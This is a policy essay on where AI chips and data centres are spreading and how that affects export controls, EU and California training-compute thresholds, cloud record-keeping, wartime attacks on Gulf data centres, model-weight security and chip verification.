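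Any operator using advanced US-designed chips now has to find out which customers have Chinese parent companies, add up the computing power it provides to them, and get a licence before the total passes 12,000,000 TPP. The table shows how much of an operator's capacity this threshold represents, counting all its Chinese customers together. It assumes that Cassava uses H100s and that ByteDance fills Pecém with GB300s.

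| Site or operator | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Share that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 253,000 | 0.3% |
| Pecém, Brazil | 250,000 | 0.3% |
| Yotta, India | 16,000 | 5% |
| Cassava, South Africa only | 3,000 | 25% |
| Cassava, all five countries | 12,000 | 6% |

Under the new control, G42 in the UAE needs permission to rent significant compute to a Chinese company, even if the chips were imported without a licence. The control also covers chips outside G42's agreement with Microsoft. Several companies share the work at Stargate UAE, and their contracts should specify which of them checks the customers. Humain, in Saudi Arabia, already needs a licence for each delivery, which gives BIS a chance to ask about its tenants. The new control also applies between deliveries.

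Indian operators can import chips without a licence, so for a company like Yotta this requirement may be the main US export rule it has to follow. A Chinese phone maker's Indian subsidiary counts as Chinese, even if all its staff and users are in India. Google has to apply the same test at Visakhapatnam, because American buyers are exempt from the five-country requirement but not from this one.

At Pecém, the recommender exemption could exclude TikTok's video ranking from the remote-access control, but the separate licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Brazil would still apply. The 90-day period does not help because the site has not opened.

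Cassava has to decide whether its sites are linked. It could provide up to 760 H100s to Chinese customers in each country without a licence if its fibre network merely connects separate clusters, but only 760 in total if it runs the five sites as one cloud.

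## Rules that depend on the size of a training run

The US remote-access control is based on the number of chips a customer can use, while the main AI safety laws put duties on a developer once the computation used to train its model passes a threshold. Neither the European Union's threshold nor California's depends on where the chips are, so training in Abu Dhabi or Ceará doesn't exempt a developer from either law. But a data centre's records are the main independent evidence of how large a run was, and those records are now held in more countries.

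### Who has to comply

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Above the higher threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Its provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

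For most language models, a simple formula gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission chose training compute as its measure because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can easily estimate. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. For example, a system that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose.

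The European duties apply to any company that makes a model available in the EU, wherever the company is established, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If G42 trained a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in Abu Dhabi, it would have to comply if it sold access to a German bank, but not if it sold only to customers in the Gulf. If G42 excluded European use but a German company built the model into a product for the EU anyway, the German company would become the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

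A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is unusually capable. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

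California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers wherever they train their models. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. An American company that trained a model of this size at Stargate UAE would have the same duties as if it had trained it in Texas. California would find it much harder to enforce the law against an Emirati developer that did no business in the state.

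India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia appear to have no training-compute threshold in force. India's government issued voluntary guidelines in November 2025 instead of proposing a new law, and the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 sorts systems by risk and use. These countries therefore leave the regulation of the largest models trained there to EU and California law, and a model for purely local use could fall outside both.

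A host state could attach a duty to the site instead. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that Norway makes data-centre operators register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. That rule applies whoever the customer is and wherever the model ends up, but it needs officials who can tell whether the details are true.

Many AI companies in host states will adapt other companies' models rather than train their own, and most of them will stay below the European thresholds. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about three months of computation on 1,024 H100s.

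### How long a run takes

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The time a cluster needs is therefore

seconds = threshold ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>).

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. The table compares clusters of several sizes, counting newer chips as H100-equivalents.

| Cluster | H100s or equivalents | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU) | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (California) |
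|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 253,000 | 1 day | 11 days |
| Round-number example | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| IndiaAI Mission, official count | 34,381 | 8 days | 84 days |
| Yotta, India | 16,000 | 18 days | 6 months |
| Cassava, South Africa | 3,000 | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| Small national cluster | 1,024 | 9 months | 7.7 years |

The Indian figure is the most misleading, because the chips are spread across 14 providers and no developer could use them all for a single run. The times are also too long for clusters of faster chips. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s, which are about 2.5 times as fast as H100s, would need only 12 days for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The calculation leaves out breakdowns, failed runs and preliminary experiments, all of which use up chip time.

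The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is now low. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up in Bengaluru or São Paulo could raise. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the Act's consolidated text of 27 July still had the original number.

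Raising the threshold would spare companies well behind the frontier some expensive work. But better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same compute, so a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026 may be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Since a provider can contest the classification, keeping a low threshold for notification seems reasonable, so long as the Commission answers quickly. Any fixed threshold will become outdated. If a developer's compute grew as fast as the world's has, about 3.3-fold a year, it would go from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two years.

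### Cloud companies as record keepers

Both laws rely heavily on developers to report their own totals. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes also getting information from the companies that rent out the chips. The proposal follows the example of banking, where anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report certain transactions.

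A cloud company would first verify the identity of any customer who wanted enough chips to train a frontier model, and of the customer's ultimate owner. It would record which chips the customer used and for how long, and tell the government about very large runs. Where the law allowed, it would refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules. Few customers rent on this scale, so ordinary customers would notice nothing. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days needs around 60,000 H100s at 34% of top speed. By the arithmetic above, about 32,000 would be enough, but even that is twice what Yotta has.

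Cloud companies already collect most of the necessary data to bill their customers. If a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days, the invoice alone is enough to work out that the customer could have completed about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but not whether it did one large training run, several small ones or no training at all.

The company can look for signs of a large training run in how the chips behave, without reading the customer's code or data. Such a run usually keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software distinguished ten types of AI workload with 95% accuracy, but they warn that real data centres are more varied than the test data.

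A detector with a 5% error rate can also produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were frontier training runs, it would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore want companies to ask customers what they are doing and use the software to decide whose answers need a closer look. Checking which data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, would require new tools that prove such facts without revealing anything else.

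The proposal is weaker where the operator is its own main customer. Google will run its own services at Visakhapatnam, and ByteDance has reserved all of the initial capacity at Pecém. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's internal use too, with outside scrutiny, because a cloud company and a developer that profit from the same model have an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting. The IndiaAI pool is an easier case because the government pays part of each bill, so it presumably already knows who is renting the chips.

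### The American rule and conflicting laws

The United States began to build part of this system and then stopped. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. In January 2024 the department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Critics said this would intrude on privacy and drive customers to foreign competitors while doing little against hackers.

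President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks also rested on an older order about cyberattacks, which Trump had signed in January 2021. The department could therefore have gone ahead with them, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The remote-access control of November 2026 gives operators a new reason to investigate their customers, but only to identify those with Chinese or other embargoed parent companies. A French company could rent 50,000 chips in India for two months, and the operator would not have to report the run to the US government. No Indian rule appears to require a report to the Indian government either.

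If the US revived the reporting duty, American operators abroad could face contradictory laws. For example, if the US ordered Google to report a German customer's training run at Visakhapatnam and India made such records confidential, Google would have to break one country's law or turn the customer away. Many operators would probably refuse the customer. Heim and colleagues think the privacy problem is manageable because data protection law mainly covers individuals, and these customers are companies.

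Trust is a bigger obstacle, because customers may well doubt that American officials would use records of training runs only for safety. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open more than 42,000 accounts.

Heim and colleagues suggest that in allied countries, operators could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with the US government. In the example, the report on the German customer would go to the German government. The Indian government would receive no information, although the chips, power supply and building are in India. A host state that wants this information will have to require it by law or make it a condition of the site's permits or tax relief.

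### Compute North and Compute South

Whether a host state can regulate training depends on the chips it hosts. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list all of the companies' public cloud regions and the Nvidia AI chips on offer in each. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

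They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries and territories offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, which together is nearly half.

The paper divides the world by type of chip. "Compute North" places had Nvidia's A100 or H100, which developers were using to train large models. "Compute South" places had only the V100, a 2017 chip still adequate for running models. The remaining countries had none of these chips in public clouds, and the paper calls them the "Compute Desert".

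Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a government in the North can intervene when a developer brings a model to a local data centre for training, for example by requiring an audit of the data first. A government in the South can influence which systems run on local chips, but has much less say in how developers make them. Wú told TIME that countries in the South risk depending on richer countries' AI systems without any say in how those systems work.

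The North was the larger group of hosts, with 17 members to the South's 13. India was in the North because one of its regions offered A100s. The South included Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, but also Switzerland and Taiwan. The UAE was in the Desert because none of its three cloud regions offered the chips.

Three years later, the UAE has two finished buildings with room for the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. The number of countries with AI data centres has grown much less. The later Oxford and Aalto study found AI data centres in 32 countries by June 2025, but it covered nine cloud providers rather than six, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that compute has grown mostly in places that already had some, with a few large exceptions in the Gulf.

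The census classified regions by type of chip, because cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. A region with 50 A100s was therefore enough to put a country in the North, although nobody could train a large model there in a reasonable time. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips, and it did not consider the operator's nationality. Richardson and colleagues criticise this last omission, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues themselves list the operator's nationality as a subject for further research.

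A more useful test now is whether a single site could complete a threshold-sized run in about three months. Once its chips are installed and working, Stargate UAE will easily pass at both the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Yotta passes at the European threshold if enough of its chips are at one site. Cassava's planned South African site would roughly reach the European threshold, but not California's. Brazil may pass at both when Pecém opens, depending on which chips ByteDance gets. Chile and Kenya have no site known to come close to either.

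Passing this test gives a government only the opportunity to regulate. None of these host states appears to require an audit before training, and a state that introduced one might lose the business to a neighbour. Training is especially easy to move because it doesn't need to be near users, unlike running a chatbot or a voice assistant.

### Training across several sites, and heavier inference

Developers can already train one model in more than one building. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, using its own fast network. Training over long distances is still inefficient because the links are slow, but it is becoming less so as developers find ways to exchange data less often.

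Splitting a run across sites makes no legal difference to the European or Californian threshold, because both count all the compute that went into the model, wherever the chips were. But it does make the total harder to check. If the sites are in three countries, each host country and each cloud company has records of only part of the run, and it might be that none of them sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies share information about large customers in a form that protects confidentiality. That would be fairly easy among a few American operators, but much harder if G42, Reliance and ByteDance also had to take part.

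Heavier use of inference causes a different problem, because a model that spends longer on each question can give much better answers without adding to its training total. Two models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how many chips their owners use to run them. Developers also use inference within training, when a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The AI Act's preamble counts work intended to improve a model before its release, including generating artificial training data, so at least some of this inference should count towards the total under the Act. A cloud company monitoring the chips may find it hard to tell such work from ordinary customer traffic.

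Thresholds could also cover deployment, for example by counting the compute used to run a model. Heim and colleagues point out that the compute used for inference indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. Such a rule would give countries that host inference sites more to do, since the relevant records would be in Querétaro and Johannesburg as well as Virginia. But if a host country made the rule too burdensome, companies might serve its citizens from abroad.

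India and Brazil would do better to copy the EU and place obligations on developers that sell models in their markets. Few developers would give up that many users to avoid some paperwork. Kenya and Chile have much smaller markets, so they would probably need to act with their neighbours.

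## War, seizure and theft at overseas sites

Export licences and training thresholds are of little use if a missile destroys the data centre, the host government takes it over, or somebody copies the model inside. Some sites in the Gulf turned out to be much more exposed than a data centre in Virginia, which faces some of the same dangers but is out of range of any hostile army's drones.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

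The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, AWS said only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut the power, including the generators. AWS later confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and damage to a third site, in Bahrain, from a nearby strike, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026). Water from the firefighting caused further damage. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that banking, payment and food delivery services failed.

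Bahrain suffered most. Drones disrupted the AWS region there again later in March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Losing a second group of data centres in April took the region completely offline. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify this, but CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that satellite images showed extensive damage. CNN counted at least five data centres attacked by August, including one in Iran that the United States hit.

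On 15 September AWS announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will last at least ten months.

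AWS had designed for independent failures. It divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep running if one fails. If three zones each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But an attacker can choose to strike several zones, so their failures are not independent. Dalatey (2026) reports in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored* that AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

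The attacks hit ordinary cloud sites, and none appears to have hit Stargate UAE. An AI developer would find it harder to recover from such an attack than an ordinary cloud customer would. A bank with a backup can move to a European region, which usually has some spare servers. OpenAI could copy a model out of Abu Dhabi just as easily, but it would then have to find the equivalent of 253,000 H100s elsewhere.

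### Tenants, insurers and a new design

OpenAI, the planned main tenant of Stargate UAE, had not signed a lease by mid-September, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. The war may not be the only reason for the delay. If OpenAI still has not signed, the UAE has finished two buildings without a contract from their intended tenant.

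The UAE is protecting the first phase and rethinking the rest. *中东战火波及AI基建* (Cailian Press, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report on the revised plan, lists interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and underground halls. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, inside mountains. Dispersing the remaining 4 GW wouldn't stop anyone training large models in the UAE. If G42 split it among ten sites, each could still hold about 500,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as the first two buildings.

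Large data centres are hard to insure fully even without the risk of war. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, reports that up to half the value of the largest campuses may be uninsured. Ordinary property policies also exclude war, so an owner in the Gulf needs separate cover. A broker at Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering whether to build and that some insurers would not take certain risks. If war cover cost 1% of a site's value a year, covering the first two Abu Dhabi buildings would cost about $76 million a year, compared with about $88 million for their computers' electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

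A sovereign wealth fund can absorb war damage to a data centre, while a private company with bank loans usually needs insurance against it. War risk may therefore shift ownership in the Gulf from American companies to state-backed ones like G42 and Humain. The US government would then have fewer operators there that it could give orders to.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Early in the war, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites. Iran said it attacked the Bahrain site again in July because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

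Under the usual legal test, from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most governments accept this definition as customary law that binds everyone.

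One military customer can be enough to make a shared data centre a military objective. Even then, the attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Deaths and injuries clearly count as civilian harm, but lawyers disagree about whether lost bank records do.

The test applies to each building separately, so Amazon's Pentagon contract doesn't make every Amazon site a target. Iran's argument depends on what was running in Bahrain, which neither Amazon nor the Pentagon has made public. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the article doesn't give the location. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for giving the Gulf sites a military role. That role may explain why Iran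 chose them, but it isn't enough to show whether a particular strike was lawful.

The Pentagon's law-of-war manual permits attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exports. Most other governments reject this standard, but Iran could try to use it to justify hitting a purely commercial data centre, and Washington would find it harder to object because the standard is its own.

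The legal status of a training site depends partly on its purpose, which lawyers read as its intended future use. A cluster training a model for an intelligence agency would probably qualify as a military objective, but one training a general chatbot that an army might buy later probably would not. Governments that host both military and civilian computing have a duty to keep them apart where feasible, and the UAE's idea of moving military computing into mountains would help it do so.

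### What a host could do with seized chips

How much a host government gains by taking over a data centre depends on who already owns it. Humain is to own and operate its Nvidia sites, so the Saudi state has nothing to seize there, and the danger is a breach of licence conditions. At Stargate UAE, where G42 probably owns the chips, seizure would mean shutting out OpenAI and Oracle. The government would take hardware from an American company only at sites like Google's in Visakhapatnam. Google's own chips would be hard to use after a seizure, because they depend heavily on software that only Google maintains.

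A government that held the Abu Dhabi chips could run freely available models for its ministries, rent the capacity to a Chinese developer, or train a model of its own. It could pass California's training-compute threshold in 11 days using the first two buildings.

Losing the supplier's support would affect a seized site more slowly. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switch. Installed software keeps working without updates, although security flaws go unfixed and new models may run poorly. Spare parts run out gradually. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults, but not every fault ruins a chip. If a seized site lost 10% of its chips a year, it would still have 73% of them after three years.

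Skilled staff are the most immediate constraint. Someone has to diagnose faults every few hours, and the foreign engineers would probably leave at once. Kenya or Chile would struggle, but the UAE could manage better than most hosts because Emirati institutes have trained their own language models.

The risk of losing future chip supplies is the strongest deterrent to seizure for a government with long-term plans. The few companies that Heyes identifies as controlling advanced chipmaking would be unlikely to supply a government that had just seized American hardware. The Gulf states also own assets in the United States that Washington could freeze. The prospect of these losses would hardly restrain a government that expected war or a supply cut-off anyway.

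Coercion is more likely than outright seizure. A host could delay a grid connection until a cloud company handed over a dissident's files, or demand priority for its own ministries. Such pressure can look like ordinary regulation, and the operator may prefer to give in quietly. Chavez explains that the arbitration clause in Microsoft's agreement with G42 keeps disputes out of Emirati courts. But the clause binds G42, not the Emirati government that might apply the pressure.

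### Protecting model weights abroad

Every site that serves a model needs a copy of its weights, so each new inference site is another place where they could be stolen. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes 38 ways of attacking model weights, from hacking to bribery and physical break-ins. It defines five security levels, and only the highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

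No US law appears to require a particular level of security for weights, at home or abroad. The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the largest closed models' weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires them to guard those weights against theft. Both laws apply wherever the developer's chips are. The Gulf deals add terms for particular sites.

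| Site | Who runs the AI systems | Who controls the building | Extra US terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US site | US company | US company or landlord | None specific to the site |
| Microsoft systems at G42 | Microsoft | G42 | Licence conditions and the assurance agreement |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle (expected) | G42 | Security conditions, mostly unpublished |
| Humain's Nvidia sites | Humain | Humain | Licence conditions |

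Some Gulf sites have stricter written terms than a site in Texas, and they need them more because the host government has authority over the guards, the local technicians and the police who would investigate a theft. Chavez reports that Microsoft considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of G42's building. In October 2025 he found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE.

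Technical defences help most against remote hackers. In 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so that security staff have time to notice someone sending out a large file. Such limits don't stop a technician who walks out with a drive. Encrypting a model's weights while the chips use them would protect against that, but in October 2025 academic researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that defeats some of this protection with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host government can arrange.

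The safest policy is to keep the newest models at home and serve older ones abroad. That would disappoint a host that was promised the best models, but a thief would get only a model the developer was about to replace. Chinese developers face the same problem, and ByteDance would have reason to worry about American intelligence if it kept its best weights at Pecém.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the vulnerability of AI projects could help keep the peace. They consider the possibility of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A state that controlled it alone might dominate all others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would try to stop the project.

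To sabotage a rival's AI project, a government could use spies to corrupt a training run, hackers to damage the chips or the power supply, or missiles to destroy the data centre. If every government expects such sabotage, none can count on winning the AI race, and each has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments make clear which projects would provoke an attack, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

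A rival should attack, on this reasoning, if

*q* × *H* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the attack stops the project, *H* is the harm the rival expects if the project succeeds, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

A site in a third country probably has a lower *C*. Bombing Abu Dhabi is less dangerous than bombing Texas, because it doesn't strike the territory of a nuclear power. But *q* may be lower by much more. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings would have held 1.7% of the world's AI compute in January 2026, and American developers could continue the work at home from a saved copy. If *H* is 100, an attack on a project's main site with *q* = 0.5 is worth up to 50, so a rival would attack even if *C* were 20. An attack on a minor overseas site with *q* = 0.05 is worth only 5, so a rival would not attack even if *C* were only 10.

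Attacking an overseas site is therefore a poor way to stop an American project, unless the developer concentrates its largest training run there, though it would work better as a warning. Iran's strikes show that a government will attack American data centres abroad. But Iran was already at war and wanted to cause economic and military damage, so the strikes are weak evidence of what China would do in peacetime.

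Many critics doubt that rivals would know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that governments could miss real progress or mistake harmless work for a breakthrough. Supporters can reply that deterrence has never required perfect intelligence, and that fear of a mistaken attack might make developers more open, though relying on this is risky. Mistakes are also more likely when a third country is involved, since an unexplained fire at a data centre in Abu Dhabi could be the work of Iran or China, or an electrical accident.

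Developers can also make their sites harder to destroy. In response to Iran, the UAE plans to disperse its data centres and build halls underground. This would also hinder Chinese sabotage, and so weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to preserve. The protection is limited, because an underground gigawatt site still needs power lines and cooling equipment on the surface.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker still. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before the project has harmed anyone. A government may hesitate to start a war over a forecast. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that it can begin with covert sabotage and escalate only if that fails. But even covert sabotage in a third country violates the host's sovereignty, and the host may be a valuable partner. China trades heavily with the UAE and would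 put that trade at risk by sabotaging a site there.

It would be easier for China to ask the UAE to intervene than to fire missiles at Stargate UAE. The Emirati government could halt a training run there by cutting the power. The United States would press it not to, and the Emirati government, under pressure from both countries, would want to know what was running on the chips.

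## Finding and inspecting data centres in many countries

To find out what the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre are running, an inspector has to get into the building and know how many chips should be there. If nobody has declared a site, someone has to find it first.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks. The first is to check declared computing, where inspectors confirm that a developer's models came from the work it reported and have the properties it claims. The second is to search for undeclared computing, which means accounting for all the chip time at known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips. The second task depends more on geography and starts with a count of chips.

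### Counting chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Monitors could record each chip there and follow it through server assembly to its first owner. The spread of data centres does not affect this step, since the supply chain stays the same.

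To track AI chips after delivery, governments would need a registry. Every owner would report which chips it holds and where, and would notify a regulator when it sold any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in under a year. Existing chips would be harder to cover, because millions were in use before anyone kept a central list. But if world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a registry of new chips alone would cover about 70% of compute after one year and 91% after two, provided every manufacturer, including Huawei, took part.

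A registry has to be very accurate to be of much use on its own. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so a 1% error would be 150,000, and a single cluster of that size could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 19 days. The error would matter far less if the missing chips were spread across hundreds of universities and small firms, but the total alone doesn't show whether they are.

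New host countries make chip resales more work to track. If an Indian cloud company sells used H100s to a Kenyan one, India has to remove the chips from its national register and Kenya has to add them to its own under the same serial numbers. Countries do this routinely for aircraft, but most host states have no office that does it for chips.

### Checking location by signal delay

A registry entry records where an owner says a chip is, and a signal-delay check can confirm that the chip is near that place. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from the AI news site Transformer,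 reports that a demonstration on Nvidia H100s succeeded, and that the method reveals neither a chip's exact position nor the data it is processing.

A quick reply shows that a chip is close, but a slow one may only be due to a slow network. The check is therefore more useful in some countries than in others. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,800 km from the nearest part of southern China, so a chip that replies to a landmark there within 18 milliseconds cannot be in China. Abu Dhabi is only about 240 km from the Iranian coast, so a reply has to arrive within 2.4 milliseconds to rule out Iran. Africa lacks landmarks, and one in Johannesburg would do little to locate a chip in Nairobi, almost 3,000 km away.

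More landmarks would solve much of this at modest cost. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the world needs 100 to 500 of them, at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5–12.5 million a year, roughly the price of 60 to 310 AI chips, including each chip's share of the server cost.

Location checks that could withstand a determined government are further off. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought checks robust enough for a treaty between rival states were at least two years away. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still thought such technical methods needed substantial research. For now, the checks are better suited to catching commercial smugglers than to policing an agreement between the United States and China.

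### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already runs a check of this kind on some of its customers' chips. In December 2025 it described its Fleet Intelligence software as an optional tool for monitoring chips' temperature, power use and performance. On 30 November 2026 it made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Under the new requirement, reported in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), these firms must verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits.

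The software combines operating data from the servers with signal delay, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Even if each chip were as fast as a GB300, together they would make up less than 2% of the world's compute at the start of 2026. The software estimates which country a chip is in, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters. That is enough to flag possible diversion, but not to show which building in Mumbai holds a cluster.

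Yotta in India and Cassava in Africa presumably count as neoclouds. Google at Visakhapatnam does not, though Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Nvidia has this information and the Commerce Department can ask for it, but a host government does not get it automatically.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. It has tried to address this concern with a new compliance chief who will report to Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The Korean news site iNews24 reports that Nvidia will continue visiting overseas customers after delivery. It also says Huang had returned as chief executive on 23 November, the day the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on an export-control list.

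Congress may turn such checks into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism to detect diversion. In November 2026 negotiators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The final text was due in December.

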